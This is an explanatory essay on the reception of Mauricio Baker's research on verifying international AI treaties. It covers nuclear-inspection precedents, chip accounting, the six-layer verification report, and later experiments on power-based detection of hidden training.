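# The reception and influence of Mauricio Baker's work on verifying AI treaties

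## 2023: Baker's nuclear study beside the work of Shavit and Heim

Mauricio Baker is an AI policy researcher at RAND, an American research organisation. According to a biography from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Baker works mainly on export controls on AI hardware and the verification of international agreements on AI, has a master's degree in computer science from Stanford, and previously did contract work for OpenAI. While contracting for OpenAI's Policy Research Team, Baker wrote *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a study of what half a century of nuclear inspections can teach about verifying a treaty on AI. Two years later, at RAND, Baker led a report on six separate ways to verify compliance with such a treaty.

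Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement follow its rules. Baker imagines the few countries leading in AI agreeing that no high-risk training run may start until an independent safety auditor approves it. Each government would want to know that developers in the other countries were also waiting for approval. If governments cannot check this, cheating carries little risk, and each has a reason to cheat first in case another does. But governments and companies will turn away inspectors if the inspections reveal their military or commercial secrets.

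Developers make AI systems from data, algorithms and compute, the computing power that trains and runs a model. Inspectors could check compute more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. Compute comes from AI chips, high-end processors specialised for this work, and a leading model needs thousands of them in a building with a large power supply. An inspector can find such a building and count the chips in it. Compute governance is the monitoring, allocation or restriction of these chips to steer AI development. Baker's study is limited to this approach and considers only rules on training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips.

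### The nuclear record

Baker sorts nuclear agreements into three groups. In the first, states without nuclear weapons promise never to build them, mainly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this promise through safeguards, which are accounting, inspections and surveillance meant to show that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its nuclear sites and keeps a ledger of the material at each. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and compare the ledger with what they count, weigh and sample. Seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms reduce how much they have to recount. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion.

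The second group of treaties limited the missiles, bombers and warheads of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The earliest relied only on national technical means, which are each state's own satellites and other remote sensors. The INF Treaty of 1987, START I and New START added data exchanges and on-site inspections under annual quotas. Test bans, the third group, rely on sensors for verification. These detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles from a nuclear explosion, and the main international network has about 300 of them.

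Baker reports that the strongest widely used system in each group has no known major failure. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although seven pursued them. The sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The United States accused Russia of secretly developing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, but the accusation came about five years after the work began. Baker tentatively considers the monitoring adequate, partly because Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation.

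The IAEA's earlier agreements under the treaty did worse. They concentrated on sites that states had declared and gave inspectors little power to look for others. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under such agreements without the agency noticing. Iraq, which came nearest to a bomb, ran its programme in buildings next to sites the inspectors were visiting, and the programme's full extent became known only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to search for undeclared activity. The agency still relies on national intelligence services. In three of the four countries where it investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities, it had learned of them mainly or entirely from these services.

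The strongest verification systems have a clean record, but they have rarely been tested. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme with an Additional Protocol in force. Inspectors there found unexplained uranium particles at three sites but could not establish what had happened. Neither superpower seems to have attempted the most serious violation available to it, keeping strategic weapons far above the limits. The systems may have deterred them, or they may have had other reasons to comply, and the record does not show which. Baker also concedes that a sufficiently well-kept secret would not appear in any public count.

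### From nuclear sites to data centres

Baker compares the difficulties of verifying AI treaties with those of verifying nuclear ones, rather than arguing that AI verification will work because nuclear verification did. From the negotiating history, Baker collects the objections that governments and industries raised against inspections and sets aside those that look minor or easily met in the case of AI. That leaves secrecy and security, direct cost, and the lack of legal powers and precedents. Baker counts a difficulty as manageable if states adopted a nuclear verification system that faced an equal or greater one, and the system worked.

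Nuclear arms control has already dealt with some of the secrecy problems that an AI treaty would raise. States might have to disclose where their data centres are, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear missile bases. Inspectors might have to stand close to sensitive equipment, as they did under New START, when they counted warheads through soft covers that hid the design. But no nuclear inspector has ever had to establish which program a processor ran last month. The conclusion therefore depends first on someone developing chip-checking methods that protect private data, resist sabotage and have an acceptable cost. As evidence that this may be possible, Baker points to the design that Shavit worked out at Harvard at about the same time, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

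As a second preparation, Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI, with legal powers flexible enough to extend when the political will appears. The recommendation is based on how nuclear verification grew. IAEA safeguards first covered research reactors, then all declared nuclear facilities, and only in the 1990s undeclared ones. American and Soviet inspectors visited intermediate-range missile sites before long-range ones. Flexibility matters because the Additional Protocol, which strengthened safeguards after Iraq, needed ratification state by state, and many states still have not adopted it.

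Baker concludes that if both preparations were made, the main foreseeable problems of verifying a treaty on large-scale AI training would be reduced to a scale that states have handled before. Baker calls this "qualified optimism" and the preparations "tall orders". In 2023, the first of these preparations was still an unfinished research programme. The study does not cover other reasons a treaty might fail or be unwise. An appendix covers differences between nuclear technology and AI as well as similarities.

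### Counting chips as inspectors count uranium

Baker sketches a scheme for AI chips to show that nuclear accounting could be applied to them, but warns that it is an illustration, not a policy proposal. States would report the locations of their chips and chip-making machines. Every chip would have a unique identifier, and data-centre-quality chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, stores and scrapping sites, or in transit between them. A chip at an undeclared location must therefore have been secretly produced or diverted, and Baker's scheme includes checks against both.

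| Route to a hidden chip | Baker's checks |
|---|---|
| A declared factory under-reports its output | Instruments on production machines; records of material purchases; continuous monitoring of exits |
| A declared factory runs undeclared machines | Inspections; checks of floor plans; purchase records; continuous monitoring of exits |
| A state builds a secret factory | Satellites and other national technical means; suppliers' sales records; inspections of suspect places |
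| An owner removes chips from a data centre or store | Random checks of identifiers; video cameras |
| Chips disappear in transit | Video cameras; random checks at declared data centres and stores |
| An owner pretends to scrap chips | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction, or a storage period that leaves the chips obsolete |

Each route meets at least two layers of defence. Hidden chips are useless until installed, so Baker adds at least two layers for finding them in place, such as satellite images and records of who buys data-centre equipment. Tips and interviews bring the total to at least five. Three layers protect against tampering with chips at known sites: inspection of a random sample, video surveillance, and human sources again. These counts probably overstate the scheme's strength a little, because purchase records and cameras appear several times in the table. A state that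 learned to defeat one of them would weaken several defences at once.

The cost estimate is even rougher, as Baker says. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while estimates of the number of large data centres in the world ran from 100 to 1,000, not all of them with cutting-edge AI chips. These figures compare inspections with sites, so the result depends on how often inspectors visit each site. Visiting 1,000 sites once a year would take fewer inspections than the IAEA carries out, while visiting them monthly would take 12,000, about four times as many. Baker's "roughly similar" covers anything less than ten times larger, so it would include even monthly visits.

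Two other estimates support the same conclusion. Assuming a deliberately inflated world stock of 2.5 billion chips, a 90% chance of catching a violation would require about 580,000 chip examinations a year if the violation used 10,000 chips, or 58,000 if it used 100,000. Baker's figures for the IAEA total about 165,000 seals and items. On the harsh assumption that AI chips generate all of the world's output, interruptions to data centres would cost about 0.006% of gross world product, compared with 0.002% for nuclear plants. These estimates cover only inspections, and building verification features into chips and running them would cost extra.

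### How to find out what a chip has been doing

An inspector with a complete register of chips still could not tell whether their owners had trained something forbidden. Shavit asks how a government could detect a training run that broke agreed rules, even if the developer were another government with skilled hackers. The paper considers runs at least as large as the one that produced Chinchilla, the DeepMind language model in its title.

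Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large model has too many weights for one chip, so each chip holds a slice. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software pauses the chip at random moments, copies the slice into the owner's storage and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of those exact weights. The software stores the hash where only it can write, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before a pause.

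The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, consisting of the data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved along the way. When inspectors find a fingerprint on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that produced the fingerprinted weights. Repeating the entire run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors rerun only a few stretches between saved copies and check that each result is close to the next copy (hardware noise rules out an exact match). They do this on a set of chips that both sides trust, cut off from any network, so that the inspectors never see the raw data. Once they accept the transcript as genuine, they can check it against the rules, for example a limit on total compute or on the model's score in a test of dangerous skills.

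Inspectors cannot examine every chip, but they can detect a violation from a random sample. Suppose 1% of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run. The chance that 300 randomly drawn chips include none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% of the chips took part, the same confidence requires a sample of about 3,000. The required sample size depends mainly on the share of chips used in the run and hardly at all on how many chips the owner has.

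Shavit's formula also requires the sampled chip to have saved a snapshot during the run. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day window, about 95% of the chips used in a violating run would hold one, which raises the 300 samples in the example to about 315. Shavit then works through a global case with ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and a rule on training runs above 10²⁵ operations. A violator could reach that threshold in a month with roughly 1,300 chips, or 0.013% of the stock. A 90% chance of detection within 30 days would require about 232,000 samples a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The guarantee covers only runs that go on to at least twice the threshold.

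Sampling works only if inspectors have a complete list of chips, so the last part of the design tracks chips from the factory onward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips. Governments would monitor those plants' output and keep a directory of chip owners, which inspectors would verify as they sampled.

Shavit presents these as open problems, and the transcript check is the hardest of them. Researchers had built similar checks to prove who owns a model, and other researchers had fooled those checks. A treaty needs a stronger one, because the cheat knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original training cost. The chip's software also could not reliably tell AI training from other heavy workloads, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay outside the system. Hundreds of thousands of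 older chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. Once a forbidden model exists, anyone who holds its weights can copy them undetected.

### Heim and the case for governing compute

Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, approaches the subject from a policy perspective. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should work through compute because of four properties. Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power; one with 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable, since anyone can count them and look up their speed. The supply chain is also concentrated, as TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography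 machines that only ASML builds.

The paper concludes that these properties could let a government do three things: see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules. Treaty verification falls mostly under the first. The third includes hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to a chip that help monitor or limit its use. One such mechanism would throttle a chip's connections outside an approved group, so that nobody could join thousands of chips into a training cluster. Another would make a chip slow down or stop unless a regulator renewed its digital licence.

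Sastry and colleagues are cautious about these mechanisms. They describe enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative", with its feasibility and robustness unproven, and offer their examples as directions for research. Any addition to a chip may create a new security hole, and an attacker could use a remote off-switch to shut down the computers it was meant to regulate. They therefore want such mechanisms used only alongside ordinary legal enforcement. Heim was a lead author, but the paper has 19 authors and states that none of them necessarily agrees with every claim, so these limits may not exactly match his own views.

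They also see limits to compute governance as a whole. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability every year, and training spread over many small data centres would be harder to detect. Some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute used for a model like GPT-4. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. They reply that rules should aim at the most capable models, which will still need the most compute for as long as scaling improves performance. Baker's and Shavit's proposals depend on the same assumption.

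### Who drew on whom

The three lines of work fit together closely. Shavit supplies a technical method for learning what a chip has done, Baker provides evidence that states have accepted comparable intrusions and institutions before, and Heim and his co-authors make the wider case for using chips as the point of control. Judging by the references, the three did not develop in sequence from a single founder.

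Shavit's paper of March 2023 cites Baker's study as forthcoming, calls it closely related, and thanks both Baker and Heim for feedback. It draws on Baker for the ideas that inspectors could monitor chip production much as they monitor the production of nuclear fuel, with continuous video of key machines, and that they might find data centres through other signals. Baker in turn describes Shavit's work as concurrent and thanks Shavit for informing the study's thinking on hardware. Baker draws more heavily on Shavit than Shavit does on Baker, relying on Shavit's paper for the claim that checking chips may be technically feasible, adapting its sampling formula for the cost estimate, and following its procedure for spotting missing chips.

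Sastry and colleagues cite Shavit on chip registries and on logs that developers could show to inspectors. They cite Baker on a narrower matter, the worry that a factory might make "ghost chips" and leave them off the register. They take two remedies from the chip-accounting scheme in Baker's study: putting instruments on the manufacturing equipment and searching the factory's purchases for undeclared materials.

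## 2024 to 2026: six layers of verification and the hardware research that followed

In January 2024 two American research organisations published proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Secure, Governable Chips*, written by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposed managing national security risks from AI through mechanisms on the chips. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp, Heim and colleagues, looked for technical features that would justify exempting AI chips from American export controls. Gargiulo and Kulp cited both in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) to support the use of chip readings that an operator could not falsify.

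Kulp and Heim, who co-wrote the RAND paper, later wrote the 2025 report with Baker and others. The report lists the RAND paper and Baker's 2023 study among the starting points for its literature search.

### Four claims to check

That report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, appeared in July 2025. Baker and Kulp wrote it with Oliver Marks of the University of Bristol, Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and Heim. It considers rules on the models, data and code in large-scale AI, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. One rule would require developers to test whether a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it widely. Unlike the 2023 study, the report also covers deployment, when a finished model answers users' requests. It leaves out small-scale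 uses of AI and the question of which rules would make AI safer.

The authors reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 specialists in fields from computer security to international relations, asking them for technical answers or for errors and omissions in the findings. For the structure they started from a framework that the IAEA uses and altered it to suit AI. They divide verification into four subgoals, each a claim that inspectors must confirm:

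- Developers produced their declared models and outputs in the way they declared.
- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as an acceptable result in a safety test.
- The declarations account for all the computing done in known data centres.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of AI chips, that could be used for violations.

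If all four claims are true, nobody can have used large-scale compute to break the rules. A violator needs to defeat only one of them and would choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation at three of the subgoals and a 40% chance at the fourth, the whole system would have about a 40% chance of catching a violator. The paper notes that this reasoning leaves out a violator who combines small amounts of compute from several places.

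### The six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification in the report. They define a layer as a set of similar methods, one for each subgoal, so that a complete layer could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it observes | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The chip's own logs of its activity | The fullest view of how owners use their chips | Severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
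| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Physical quantities such as power use | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; analysis probably needs a separate set of trusted chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Simple, with precedents, and ready to start | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
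| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie without inspectors noticing |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | A state may be able to act alone | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

In the analog layer, sensors estimate how much computing a data centre did in total, and trusted chips rerun samples of the declared work to check that it happened. The declared work should then add up to the estimated total. Rerunning samples is the idea behind Shavit's earlier transcript check, which here forms part of one of the six layers.

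Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and the value of having six depends on how true that is. If three layers each missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, together they would miss one in eight. But the network taps and the analog sensors both rely on small clusters of chips that each side trusts, and a state that corrupted such a cluster could defeat both layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also both fail when everyone who knows about the violation stays loyal.

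The chip-checking methods on which Baker's 2023 conclusion depended were now one option among several. Devices outside the chip had become more important because data centres already contain many chips with poor security. Methods that rely on people had changed from extra defences to layers in their own right, and states could have them soonest. Satellite images were one of the checks in the 2023 scheme, but the 2025 report lists them only as a less robust supplement.

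The authors also worry that inspections could expose secrets, slow innovation or concentrate power. They suggest that if a verification mechanism can also block computations, several parties should have to approve any use of it for enforcement.

Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible solution to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that states could probably evade the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. For the chips, engineers need open security designs that leading manufacturers will adopt, and a way to check that a finished chip matches its design. For the taps, they must show that the data passing between chips can prove that a cluster ran only the claimed workload. The sensor problems include predicting how much power a workload should draw, finding or building suitable sensors, and enclosing servers so that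 nobody can tamper with them. Several experiments in 2026 addressed the sensor problems.

### How much computing a power meter can miss

Baker worked on one of these experiments with Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne and Emlyn Graham of MATS. They calculated how much hidden computing an inspector with only a power meter's readings could not rule out (Kimpson, Baker and Graham 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*).

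Their starting point is that the energy a computing operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An inspector who sees only the total energy has to accept any total that the declared work could explain. An operator could do that work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for something else.

Let *h* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. A declared operation costs between *c* and *d* units of energy, and a hidden one costs at least *k*. Uncertainty about the power that the machine uses for everything except computing adds an allowance *b*. Hidden operations may also run faster than declared ones, by a factor *g*. The largest amount of hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity for declared work, is then at most the smaller of these two quantities:

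*h*(*d* − *c*)/*k* + *b*  and  (1 − *h*)*g*

The limit set by energy rises with *h* because more declared work gives more cover, while the limit set by machine time falls because declared work leaves less time free. The worst case for the inspector is where the two limits meet.

On Nvidia's A100 chip, the researchers measured declared operations at 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules and hidden ones at 0.51 or more. Their overhead measurements give a *b* of about 0.26, and *g* is 2. At *h* = 0.42, both limits equal 1.16. The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the machine could have done in the declared format. This exceeds 100% because the hidden operations use a faster format.

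This bound assumes the operator has every advantage at once, which may be impossible in practice. When the researchers ran real workloads with matched energy totals, they hid up to 41% of a machine's capacity. The true worst case for this chip should therefore lie between 41% and 116%. Even 41% is a poor result, so a sensor layer that has to account for all computing cannot rely on power measurements alone.

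If inspectors also rerun the declared work on their own chips, the upper bound falls to 34%, and with further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power it falls to 5.9%. But the reduction to 34% requires inspectors to know the clock speed of the operator's chip during the work, and they have no deployable way to learn it. Without it, the bound stays near 100%. An antenna beside the rack might supply the clock speed, but the researchers have not tested this. Their measurements come from a single model of chip and its built-in energy counter, and an external meter would add uncertainty.

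### Telling training from other work

A current probe can be more useful for identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, both in training and answering requests, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training from the other two categories with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current during the step that adjusts the model's weights, because memory speed limits that step.

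They also tried four ways of disguising training, and tested each one with a classifier that had seen the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the brief fall in current raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. Every disguise slowed training, by 28% to 69%. Gargiulo and Kulp cite the six-layer report once, beside Shavit and others, for the general point that inspectors need to know what a cluster is doing. Kulp also co-wrote that report, so this research is partly the same group continuing its work.

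Kimpson, Baker and Graham also considered metering the power of a whole data centre, where many workloads mix. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), they modelled a facility that both runs training and answers requests. They concluded that an outside meter can detect training in which the chips work in step, and that hiding such training from the meter is expensive. They used simulated power traces, so the method still needs a trial in a working data centre.

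### An alarm for undeclared work

A classifier trained on examples of cheating may miss a kind of cheating that nobody anticipated. In November, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried a detector that learns only what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and idling. Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and learned the usual patterns of the declared work. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold for flagging a window as unusual. The alarm went off only if three out of five consecutive windows were unusual.

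The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. Kimpson also tested the monitor on a separate day, when bursts of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes interrupted the declared work. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds for those that raised a new alarm.

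The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for about 8.35 of those hours. The chip generated answers for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms in that time, but so short a test is statistically compatible with as many as six an hour. Even at the observed rate of one every 8.8 hours, monitors on 10,000 chips would send inspectors more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have an innocent explanation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under IAEA safeguards, which leads to further investigation but is not yet a finding of cheating.

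The method depends on the reference recording, which inspectors make while the operator controls the chip. If the recording lacks one kind of declared work, the failure is usually obvious. When idle time was missing, the monitor signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Training that runs during the recording is more dangerous, because it can cause the monitor to accept later training without raising an alarm. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some known training, but Kimpson found cases in which it passed such a test and still missed other hidden training. Someone therefore has to make sure that the operator does only the declared work during the recording. The experiment used a model with 168 million parameters on one chip, while a treaty would cover thousands of chips.

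Kimpson cites Baker and colleagues in the opening sentence for the need to verify how chips are used, and again to contrast two methods. Their 2025 report suggests recording permitted work on the inspectors' own chips, whereas Kimpson records it on the operator's. Kimpson took this approach from Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the experiment addresses questions they had left open. The detector uses measurements adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's. Kimpson had worked with Baker on the two power studies.

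### Network taps, prototypes and workshops

For the network taps, Baker and colleagues point to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. James Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple had published the first part of their FlexHEG report in April 2025 for ARIA, a British government research agency. In Baker and colleagues' version, both sides vet a device that intercepts the data passing between chips and checks it against the declared use. The FlexHEG report came out three months before the six-layer report, so it cannot have drawn on the layers, and Baker and colleagues were fitting an existing proposal into a wider system.

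Petrie and Kulp both attended a workshop of about 40 people that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, initiated to plan verification tools. According to *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a participant's account, attendees were beginning to agree on what to build and which problems to solve first. Their attendance shows that there was contact between the two lines of work, but not that either came from the other.

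By August 2026 the general press was covering the engineers. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo 2026), published in TIME, described a small group working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Amodo, a company in the field, hosted the H200 on which Gargiulo and Kulp, and later Kimpson, made their recordings. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification would let the two countries slow automated AI development without naive trust. It also appeals to nuclear verification, as Baker did in 2023, but the comparison is too common to show that Amodo drew on his work.

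The Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, hosted more than 100 researchers and engineers at the AViD workshop in May 2026. Their account, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), covers several of the problems on Baker's list. Security features in current chips can prove which software is running, but they typically cannot handle the largest models, and they give limited protection against an attacker with physical access. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype for rerunning a model's answers even though the same input does not always produce exactly the same output. Kulp and Amir Nuriyev discussed early work on power signatures. The organisers write that many of the approaches are not ready to deploy at scale.

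On 1 December 2026 David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, reached a similar view in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. David wrote that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that working verification tools would let the data centres reopen.

Proving which version of a model produced an answer attracted particular attention at AViD. Anthropic had committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could trace them to a specific set of weights. Such a signature would serve the first of Baker's subgoals, confirming that outputs came from the declared model. The organisers say companies have their own reason to want it, as protection against insiders who tamper with a model. They do not connect Anthropic's commitment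 with Baker's work, so it belongs with the parallel efforts.

At the same workshop, Baker proposed a approach for data centres whose owners cannot or will not replace their hardware. Inspectors would send challenges that a machine can answer only if its memory holds certain data, or would demand a cryptographic proof that the machine has erased its memory. A machine whose memory is full of the inspectors' data has no room for an undeclared model. Baker suggested this as a foundation for proving what a data centre is doing without the retrofitted devices that two of the six layers depend on.

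## 2023 to 2026: use in policy reports and treaty proposals

Policy researchers were using ideas from the six-layer report eleven months before it appeared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or an unauthorised data centre, and sorts them by the cooperation each one needs. A state can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and bank records without permission from the state it is monitoring. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the inspected state's consent. Chips that report their location or forbidden uses need an agreement that binds chipmakers. The survey gives precedents for each method and a way to evade it. For example, a state could hide a data centre from satellites by putting it underground and pumping its heat into a large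 body of water.

Wasil and colleagues cite Baker's 2023 study twice, both times for background, and their argument does not depend on either citation. One, alongside a 1995 article on the causes of war, supports the claim that states are more likely to agree on rules they can verify. The other is for the fact that the IAEA uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan inspections.

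Baker's influence is clearer in the footnotes, where Wasil and colleagues thank Baker for two suggestions that they say are also in Baker's upcoming report. A determined government can stop whistleblowers from contacting inspectors, so the first suggestion is to give employees a chance to speak in regular face-to-face interviews. The second is to use privacy-preserving technology, which could make inspections of AI developers less intrusive. Staff interviews later became one of Baker's six layers, although Wasil had also co-written a separate paper on interviewing AI company staff.

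### A method for accounting for compute

Scher and Thiergart (2024) make more use of Baker's work in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They plan for an opponent who might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They propose, among other measures, that both sides monitor cameras and perimeter controls at data centres, and they cite Baker's 2023 study as evidence that nuclear treaties set a precedent for this. They also list the study among four earlier works on chip registries.

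Scher and Thiergart take a method called compute accounting from the 2025 report, which was then unpublished. A data-centre operator logs every workload, inspectors confirm as many as they can, and the operator adds up the confirmed chip-hours. If the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run, the operator has shown compliance. Scher and Thiergart also cite the report for a generalised form of Shavit's re-running check.

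They also refer readers to it for progress on a problem they leave unsolved. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations while the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors then have to find out whether the undeclared third was harmless repetition or a second, secret workload.

Limits on the connections between chips, which Sastry and colleagues had suggested building into the hardware, would avoid this problem. Scher and Thiergart think these limits may be among the most effective options if governments need verification soon, because inspectors could impose them on existing chips through the networking equipment. A pod of 128 chips, for example, could still answer users' requests but could not join a large training run, regardless of what was in its logs. Better methods of training across distant sites could undermine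 the limits. Scher and Thiergart cite the 2024 RAND paper by Kulp, Heim and colleagues, not Baker, for the idea of limiting connections.

Scher and Thiergart's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an informal summary of their report in March 2026. MIRI's *Summary* describes the report's logging and re-running but does not name Baker. It has few references, so the omission is weak evidence about how much the report drew on Baker's work. Still, general readers can learn about the method without learning that Scher and Thiergart found part of it there.

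### Citations after publication

The technical paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) adopts the 2025 report's framework most fully. It reproduces material from the report with permission and takes two of the report's subgoals as the task to solve.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is much closer in subject to the 2023 study but uses Baker's work far less. Krawec looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. The paper lists the 2023 study in its references but never cites it in the text. It cites the 2025 report once, as an example of existing literature on tamper-proof chips, human inspectors and cryptographic signatures.

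Krawec discusses three tools in detail and rates an AI counterpart to the IAEA's database of public information as the most feasible. The IAEA's software collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and analysts then check the entries by hand. Researchers could build such a database for AI without any government's consent. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by companies as moderately feasible. A complete hardware inventory for each data centre gets a low rating because it needs an authority with the power to demand one.

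Baker's 2023 scheme starts from such an inventory. Baker assumes that governments have already agreed on a treaty, while Krawec is looking for steps that could begin without one.

### A roundtable for the United Nations

Baker's clearest link to an official body is participation in a roundtable that informed the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The brief names Baker among 15 experts who took part, along with Brundage, Scher and two leaders of a parallel project at Oxford, Ben Harack and Robert Trager.

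Some of the board's suggestions resemble Baker's off-chip layers. The board describes power meters and monitors on the connections between chips. Both would detect tampering, and engineers could add them to existing hardware. But the board does not say which expert contributed which idea, and the brief's notes cite Sastry and colleagues and a draft of the Oxford report, but nothing by Baker. The brief gives the views of independent scientists, not those of the United Nations. No government or parliament is known to have cited either Baker report.

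The experts disagreed about whether hardware could verify an agreement between rival states. The most optimistic estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it could not be done.

### Two reports in the same month

Two reports from July 2025 show a milder form of this disagreement. Baker and colleagues expected that states could evade the chip-based layers until researchers had solved a list of open problems. Harack, Trager and colleagues sounded more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and that rules on AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort.

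| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
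| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Every "yes" in the middle column is for a kind of agreement that Baker's report does not cover. The two reports overlap mainly on data-centre rules, where Harack and colleagues also answer "no" for now. They propose installing narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres and creating a separate data centre that all sides have checked, where inspectors could analyse evidence without exposing secrets. Baker's network taps and analog sensors depend on similar equipment.

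Harack and colleagues take a more hopeful tone without relying on easier assumptions. They deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training cheaply over many small data centres, and that better algorithms may quickly reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. Baker and colleagues consider only thousands of high-end chips running for months, so the Oxford group chose the harder case on the size of the sites.

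Much of the gap comes from timing. The Oxford "yes" applies after years of investment, whereas Baker's warning about evasion applies until the research succeeds, so both could be right. They still differ over how much of the work is research. Harack and colleagues emphasise building and installing infrastructure, while Baker's list includes steps that nobody had yet shown to be possible, such as the proof that the network taps depend on. The later finding that a power meter can miss a large amount of hidden computing supports Baker's caution about sensors, but it does not refute the Oxford forecast, which allows until about 2030 and does not rely only on power meters.

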